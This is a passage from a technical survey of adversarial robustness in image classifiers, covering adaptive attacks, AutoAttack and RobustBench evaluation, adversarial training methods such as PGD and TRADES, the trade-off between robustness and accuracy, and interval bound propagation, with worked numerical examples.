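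One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the logits jump, so the gradient is valid only over very small distances. The original tests used 20 to 40 attack steps and measured 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations around the current point, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

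Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by checking how much the logits changed when it added noise. It caught ordinary attacks because they produced images that the network either misclassified with unusually high confidence or barely misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image the same logits as a real picture from another class. When they added EOT to this attack, the detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4% to zero.

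The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Several ideas recurred, such as targeting only the most important part of a defence or choosing a loss that was easier to optimise, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

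### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein aimed more modestly for a fixed test that needs no tuning and that every new defence should at least pass. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss addresses the fixed step size of ordinary PGD, which often makes the search stall. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point found. On 43 networks it did better than the best of six ordinary PGD settings in 32 cases.
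2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss deals with masking by large logits. The basic loss is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, it is −1.5/3 = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn.
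3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest harmful perturbation. As Brooks and colleagues explain, it repeatedly applies the first-order estimate of distance from the previous section. FAB works from the slopes of the logits, not of the loss, and can succeed on some networks that mask the loss gradient.
4. Square Attack is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries per image. It is there for networks whose gradients are useless.

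The parts fail on different networks. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Croce and Hein measured for defences by Pang, Chan, Xiao and Madry and their respective colleagues. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for MNIST. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
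|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Madry (MNIST) | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Pang's network would have seemed almost fully robust if tested only with the cross-entropy attack, but it had no robustness.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and an accuracy 0.03 percentage points higher for the other. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In nine tests of randomized defences, which used a version adapted with EOT, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven. Most of the remaining reductions were a few points, and the most robust networks were trained with variants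 of adversarial training.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Because a fixed test can fail badly on unusual defences, Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

- Networks whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, for example because they round the input. Gradient attacks do not work on them, gradient-free attacks are usually weaker, and BPDA has to be fitted to each network by hand.
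- Networks that use randomness when they classify. Their answer to the same picture can vary, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and EOT is not always sufficient.
- Networks that run an optimisation loop on each input. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

The excluded kinds of defence may still work. Randomness, for example, is the basis of a family of certificates. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the ranking, and say they will relax them once there is a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

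An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, so that the organisers can run the test themselves. They mark results without weights as unverified. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the site lists the lower accuracy in a separate column.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the three gradient-based attacks achieved, which is a symptom of masking. This rule was based on Xiao's network in the table. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, so AutoAttack had exposed most but not all of the original overstatement.

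Networks with masking can still satisfy the rules. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in networks with no rounding or other non-differentiable step. The leaderboard has nevertheless become the usual source of robust networks for other studies. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 186 networks from it, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

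### How far AutoAttack still overstates robustness

For deterministic, adversarially trained networks, the remaining overstatement of robustness looks small. Adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 points in their teams' own tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) introduces BETA, an attack that does not use the substitute loss that PGD maximises, and reports the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack. This agreement is encouraging because the two attacks are built differently, but both follow gradients and could miss the same errors.

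Some newer attacks find more adversarial examples than AutoAttack does. In *AUTO-ART*, a literature review with a testing framework, Talluri (2026) reports that the margin decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. This count doesn't show how large the gains were.

Weaker tests cause larger errors on these networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) trims AutoAttack by leaving out FAB and cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its scores are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. AutoAttack can take longer to run than the network took to train, which is one reason Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give for developing a faster single attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial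 Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They also ran their attacks on a million images and got results that differed significantly from those on the ImageNet test set, so a figure may not hold for other images even if the attack is excellent.

AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of the kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes. One such defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines votes from several layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They then replaced the unusual voting rule with a plain average, computed perturbations for that easier network, and applied them to the real one, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness,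 taking more steps and changing the loss reduced it to 11.3%, and counting the best of two such attacks gave 10.9%. The gap of about 50 points is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

Defences that clean up the image before classifying it also need careful testing. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests several that compress and reconstruct the image. One withstood attacks that used gradients computed through the compressor, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks, while defences with more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy.

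In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network built from coupled oscillators, without adversarial training. The network starts from random internal states, so they used the randomized version of AutoAttack and averaged each gradient over 20 draws. They also ran black-box attacks, attacks transferred from another network, and attacks of increasing strength to look for masking. These are the right checks, but Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 draws and an attack designed around the weak part of the defence they tested. Until someone tries a comparable attack on the oscillator network, 76.63% is best read as an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which could be much lower.

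A low empirical robustness figure is much stronger evidence than a high one, because every failure comes with an altered image that anyone can check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that AutoAttack takes nearly all networks without robust training below 10% accuracy, and a better attack could not raise that figure. But the attack code has to be correct. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, a bug allowed perturbations ten times too large. The defence's author found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

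A high measured robust accuracy shows only that these attacks, with this much computation, failed on that share of the test images. It is close to the true robust accuracy only if the attacks find an error on nearly every image that has one within the perturbation ball. Researchers can test this indirectly by planting errors. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of a defended network so that every test input had a known error nearby, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. The attack found the planted error only 60% of the time, which was reason enough to distrust the original score.

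An attack that passes such a test could still miss errors that nobody planted. A certificate can limit how many it missed by giving a lower bound on robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's results, one MNIST network trained with certification in mind scored 93.96% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3 and had a verified lower bound of 93.32%. For that network, the attacks missed errors on at most 0.64% of the test images.

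## Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network on attacked images in place of the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 with their one-step attack. Most later work starts from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who stated the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

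Here θ denotes the network's weights and constants, and the average is over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training applied to that loss.

Solving the inner maximization exactly would give a guarantee. Cross-entropy is below log 2 ≈ 0.69 only when the correct class has the highest logit, so if the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the network is robust at that image. But nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network. PGD finds a high loss that may not be the highest, so a PGD loss below 0.69 doesn't prove that the network is robust at that image.

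Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to finding the maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

### One training step

The loop for one batch of images is short:

1. Pick a random starting point in the norm ball around each image.
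2. Run PGD with the weights fixed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights slightly against that gradient, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

The small network from the earlier sections shows the effect. Suppose training changes only the three numbers in its last layer, b, u and v, which all start at 1. The margin is m = b − u·h1 + v·h2. The training example is (0.5, 0) with correct class A, and ε = 0.6. Starting from the example, PGD with steps of 0.15 first raises x2 to 0.6, then raises x1, and stops at (0.65, 0.6). At that point, h1 = 1.25, h2 = 0.05 and m = −0.2.

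One update with a learning rate of 0.1 gives b = 1.055, u = 0.931 and v = 1.003. The robustness radius of (0.5, 0) rises from 0.5 to 0.566. An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would raise it only to 0.520, partly because the loss and its slope are already small there. Examples of class B would move the boundary back the other way, and a real training run has to balance the two effects.

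On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training changed these figures to 87.3% and 45.8%. A network with layers a tenth as wide lost more clean accuracy, falling from 92.7% to 79.4%, and reached a slightly lower accuracy under attack, 43.7%. Some very small networks learned successfully with ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples.

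### The cost of the attack

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with seven steps per update therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. When Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reran the original CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware for *Fast is better than free*, it took 83 hours.

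Wong and colleagues cut much of that time without reducing the number of attack steps. With a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, training with seven attack steps reached 45% accuracy under PGD in 17 minutes. "Free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, also took 17 minutes. Training with a single attack step took six minutes, but it can fail badly, as described below.

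### Why the gradient at the attacked image is used

Step 3 treats the attacked image as fixed. Strictly, a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, and the gradient ignores this. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, says when ignoring it is harmless. Write the worst-case loss as

φ(θ) = max over δ of g(θ, δ).

If g varies smoothly with θ and only one perturbation δ* maximizes g, then the gradient of φ equals the gradient of g with δ held at δ*. The worst perturbation may shift as θ changes, but this shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

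When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the slope of φ in a direction h is the largest slope of g in that direction among the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues derived the corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this corollary is false.

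Cevher gives a one-line counterexample in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, which suggests lowering θ, but doing so increases |θ|. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then assumes that moving the opposite way lowers it. That assumption fails here because |θ| increases in both directions from 0.

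Ties occur even in the small network. With ε = 0.6 around (0.5, 0), every point with x2 = 0.6 and x1 between 0.6 and 1.1 has the same worst margin of −0.2. The gradients at these points differ, but they are similar enough that a small descent step using any one of them lowers the loss at all of the points. Something similar may explain why PGD training works in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training, although ReLUs also violate the theorem's smoothness condition and PGD finds only local maxima.

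Latorre and colleagues built a method that follows the theorem correctly, and it made CIFAR-10 networks robust faster at the start of training. Ordinary PGD training still ended up better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. The researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

Cevher also objects to the attacker's use of cross-entropy, because the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause an error. With three classes, for example, one perturbation might leave both wrong logits 0.1 below the correct one, for a loss of log(1 + 2e^−0.1) ≈ 1.03. Another might put one wrong logit 0.1 above the correct one and the other 3 below it, for a loss of about 0.77. Only the second causes an error, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first. Cevher's alternative attacks each wrong class separately by maximising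 its logit minus the correct one, then trains with cross-entropy on the most successful perturbation. It is called "non-zero sum" because the attacker and trainer no longer share an objective.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failures that lower robust accuracy into two parts. The natural error is the share of images labelled wrongly to begin with, and the boundary error is the share labelled correctly but with an error somewhere in the norm ball. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

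L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the network's predicted probabilities on the unaltered image and on the attacked one, whether or not the prediction is correct. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how strongly the loss penalises this difference. As β goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary training. With a very large β, a constant classifier would be nearly optimal, since its predictions never change.

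In the small network at (0.5, 0), the probability of class A is 73%, and it falls to 45% at the worst point for ε = 0.6. The first term, the ordinary loss, is 0.31. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities (zero when they agree), is 0.16 before weighting. With β = 1 the ordinary loss is larger, but with β = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their best results, the second term contributes 0.97.

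The inner-loop attack in TRADES also differs from the one in ordinary PGD training. It searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the original image, so it needs no label, and TRADES can train on unlabelled images. The search has to start from a slightly perturbed image because the gradient of the second term of the loss is zero at the original.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a small CIFAR-10 network (ResNet-18) and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031:

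| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The trade-off worsens at higher values. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 6. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the same experiment lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

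### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Training against the one-step gradient-sign attack takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training, but often produces a network that resists no other attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. It scored 95.1% on images altered by the gradient-sign attack, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD.

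Wong and colleagues found that the collapse is sudden and named it catastrophic overfitting. In one run recorded by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network's loss surface had become curved close to each image, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards the errors. The one-step attack then fails during training, as it did earlier at (0.1, 0) in the small network, and the weight updates do not correct the problem.

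Wong and colleagues proposed starting the single step from a random point in the ball. With a step of 10/255, this gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 0.00% when the step started at the image. Exact verification confirmed the robustness of a small MNIST network trained this way, which had a verified robust accuracy of 96.8% at ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

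One explanation for why a random start helps is that it shows the network perturbations from the whole ball and not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every PGD perturbation out to a corner during training. Robustness did not suffer (50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training), so variety cannot be the reason. They argue instead that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At the recommended settings, the average ℓ2 length matches that of a plain step of about 7/255. Plain one-step training with that step size and early stopping, but no random start, gave 45.35%, practically the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

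If this explanation is right, the random start should also stop working as ε grows, and it does. It worked up to ε = 9/255 and gave 0% at 10/255. It also fails under longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Several other remedies exist:

- Early stopping checks PGD accuracy on a few training images and halts when it collapses. This rescued Wong and colleagues' plain one-step run at 38.86%.
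- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins. The network then recovers, even without random starts, although it may collapse and recover several times.
- GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the network when the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby differ in direction. In the small network, for example, the gradients at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.3) have a cosine of 0.71, and the penalty would push this towards 1. It prevented the collapse even at large radii and came close to ten-step PGD training.

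Certified training, which a later section covers, can prevent the collapse as well.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training also overfits, but more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The resistance the network learns on the training images stops carrying over to new ones. Ordinary training usually tolerates much longer runs, and accuracy on clean test images kept improving in these experiments. This differs from catastrophic overfitting because the attack still works during training.

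In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) report that the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD fell from 52.79% at the best point in training to 44.44% at the end.

The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that performs best on held-out images during training. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES and nearly all the other improvements published up to then. None of the other standard remedies they tried, such as penalties on large weights and stronger image augmentation, beat early stopping when used alone. A comparison of two methods at the end of training may therefore measure which of them overfits less.

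Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. After PGD perturbs the images, the method searches for a small change to the weights that raises the loss further, limited in each layer to about 0.5% of the size of that layer's weights. It computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights. Training then favours solutions where the loss stays low even if the weights move a little. In the experiment above, the best accuracy rose to 55.39% and the final accuracy to 54.73%, leaving a drop of only 0.66 percentage points.

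Softer labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes, also help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that all-or-nothing labels often lead to robust overfitting. Cevher reports no robust overfitting when training with the alternative attacker described above.

### What raised the scores

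If networks overfit to the attacked training images, more images should help. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers first added photographs from outside the data set. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) instead trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images, on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. They generated millions of new images, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, and mixed them into adversarial training. Accuracy at ε = 8/255 reached 66.10%, about nine points above the previous best without outside data.

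It is odd that training on generated images helps, since they contain no information beyond what is in the 50,000 originals. A plausible reason is that they fill the gaps between the originals, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing each training image. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation, since robust overfitting largely went away with enough generated images. Using a newer diffusion model to generate the images also brought robust accuracy to 70.69%.

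Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Perception Analyses*, trained many networks and used the results to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. The laws showed that earlier record-setting networks had used computation inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, the researchers beat the previous record with a network that took 20% less computation to train and 70% less to run. Their largest network reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

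The same laws predict a plateau near 90%. From a small test with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and attribute the plateau partly to some attacked images being invalid and fooling people too. The exact height of the plateau is uncertain because 90% is a long extrapolation from 74%. The observation about people matters more, because it means that 100% is not the right target for this threat model.

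The table gives the main steps on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, all measured with AutoAttack.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2021 | Generated images | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | Better generated images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | Scaling laws, larger network | 93.68 | 73.71 |
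| 2024 | MeanSparse added after training | 93.60 | 75.28 |

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, still shows the model in the last row at the top of the RobustBench ranking, and notes that no model in the ranking is newer than 2024. This model is the network in the row above with MeanSparse added, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. The oscillator network's 76.63%, discussed in the previous section, is higher but less thoroughly tested.

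ImageNet scores have risen as much. In 2020, Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 55.45% clean accuracy and 30.18% under PGD at ε = 4/255. The leading entry in July 2026, a Swin-L with MeanSparse also from 2024, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under the stronger AutoAttack. Swin-L is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns which patches should influence each other. The transformer design may account for little of the gain, since a robust Swin-L from 2023 without MeanSparse scored 59.56% under AutoAttack and a large, modern convolutional network from the same year scored 57.70%.

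Small networks trained without extra images remain far behind. Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used standard PGD training on a ResNet-18 and reported 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Adding their module, which rescales internal activations, raised AutoAttack accuracy to 47.28%. The gain looked three times as large under 20-step PGD, where accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66%.

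### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Almost every robust network is less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that no training method can always avoid this loss of accuracy, and they constructed a data distribution to prove it.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

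Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. This barely changes the first feature, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. But the attacker can shift the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, which gives them the same distribution as the weak features of the other class. The accuracy of a classifier that uses their average then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

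No way of combining the features gives both 99% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of inputs. The first feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can err on at most a fifth of those, and when the features disagree it must nearly always follow the weak ones. The attack makes the 95% of inputs whose first feature is right look exactly like inputs from the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. More data or a larger network would not change this limit.

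Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler example, in which a single input runs from 0 to 1 and the label flips every ε. The perfect classifier has 100% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while a constant classifier gets 50% on both. This is a weaker argument because the true label changes inside the norm ball, which a sensible threat model rules out.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, extend the theory for linear classifiers. They derive exact formulas that show which directions in the data have a steeper trade-off, so the severity of the trade-off depends on how the data and the attack are aligned.

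### The reply that real classes are well separated

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether real images resemble these constructions. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images from different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, this distance is about 0.21, more than three times the 0.063 needed to keep balls of radius 8/255 around two images from overlapping.

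If every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest image is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. An image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, which either fail to make the network smooth enough around the data or do so but generalise poorly.

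The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 examples. The nearest-image rule classifies its stored images perfectly but does poorly on new photographs. The distances were also measured only between images in the data set, which doesn't contain every picture that could belong to a class. Bartoldson and colleagues' test with people suggests that some CIFAR-10 images have an ambiguous picture within 8/255, although the nearest training image from another class is much farther away. The reply therefore refutes the claim that robustness must greatly reduce accuracy on data like CIFAR-10, but some loss of accuracy at this radius may still be unavoidable.

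### The sample-size argument

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attribute the difficulty of robust classification to the number of examples needed to learn it. They study two classes of d-dimensional inputs, normally distributed around opposite centres. With a suitable amount of noise, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Any method for learning a classifier robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d. Small errors in every coordinate of the estimated centre do little harm on average, but an attacker can exploit them all at once.

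For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. This figure describes how the data requirement grows in a simplified model, so it can't be used to estimate how many photographs a robust classifier needs. Still, the argument that robustness requires more data fits the experimental results well, since robust overfitting is a sign of too little data and training on generated images brought some of the largest gains.

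The number of training examples that robust learning needs depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues show that when every feature takes one of two values, a threshold on each feature removes the perturbation, and robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST is close to this case, and adversarial training seems to learn such thresholds there without having them built in. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of the three applied a threshold to the pixel values.

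The three arguments are compatible. A distribution can force a trade-off, photographs may mostly not be such a distribution, and current data sets may still be too small to learn the classifier that avoids it. The table of CIFAR-10 scores supports this reading, since both accuracies rose between 2017 and 2024, clean accuracy by more than six points and accuracy under attack by 31. For a fixed network and data set, changing the weight in TRADES still raises one and lowers the other. Some of this trade-off may be unnecessary, since Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) find in *Robust Alignment* that changing the perturbation size for training images near the decision boundary has very little effect on robustness.

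### The measured cost

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for the networks it takes from RobustBench. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the clean accuracy of these robust networks and that of two baselines: first an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, then the best ordinary network on record. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

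| Threat model | Robust networks | Same or similar architecture | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −17.88 |

The third column is the better estimate of how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary networks often differ in design from the robust ones. It is still rough, because about half of the matches use a related architecture when no figure has been published for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, while on CIFAR-10 it rises slightly, to 7.92 for ℓ∞ and 4.04 for ℓ2. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks also trained on additional data, and the measured gap might be larger if their ordinary counterparts had done the same.

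These averages include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks for ℓ∞ are 5.85 points below the best ordinary one in clean accuracy, about half the average gap, and the ten most robust ImageNet networks are 13.06 points below. The gap remains largest on CIFAR-100, where the leading robust network has 75.13% clean accuracy and 44.78% under AutoAttack, and the best ordinary network has 96.08% clean accuracy. A user who expects no attacks would lose about 21 points of accuracy there by choosing the robust network.

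## Certificates from bound propagation and exhaustive search

A verifier (a program that searches for proofs of robustness) covers all the inputs in a norm ball at once by computing a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball. If this bound is positive, the ball contains no errors. With ten classes, the verifier needs nine lower bounds, one for the margin against each wrong class. A negative bound is inconclusive because either the ball contains an error or the bound is too loose.

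A sound verifier never proves a false statement, and a complete one decides every statement given enough time. Bound propagation is fast and sound but incomplete. Splitting the problem into cases makes it complete, but the running time can grow exponentially.

The small network from the earlier sections can show how much precision each method loses. At (0.5, 0), the margin is m = 1 − h1 + h2 and the robustness radius is 0.5. For every ε up to that radius, the smallest margin in the ℓ∞ ball is 1 − 2ε.

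### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a range of possible values for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rules. Suppose the values entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, so that each lies between μ − r and μ + r. If the layer computes Wz + b, the new centres and half-widths are

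μ_new = Wμ + b and r_new = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

For the small network with ε = 0.2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The inputs have centres 0.5 and 0, and both have half-width 0.2.
2. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have centre 0.5 and half-width 0.4, so both lie between 0.1 and 0.9.
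3. These ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The margin has centre 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and half-width 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it is at least 0.2.

This proves robustness at ε = 0.2, but the true smallest margin is 0.6. A margin of 0.2 would require both h1 = 0.9, which needs x1 = 0.7, and h2 = 0.1, which needs x1 = 0.3. Each value is possible on its own, but they can't occur together. The two ranges don't reflect that both units depend on the same x1. In the real network, x1 cancels when both units are on, which leaves m = 1 − 2x2.

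The IBP bound is 1 − 4ε up to ε = 0.25, where it reaches zero, and it is negative for every larger ε, so IBP certifies only half of the true radius. In a deeper network, the bound can loosen in the same way at every layer. Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of this looseness by bounding the margin directly in the last layer instead of subtracting separate bounds on two logits, so the contribution of a unit that raises both logits equally cancels out.

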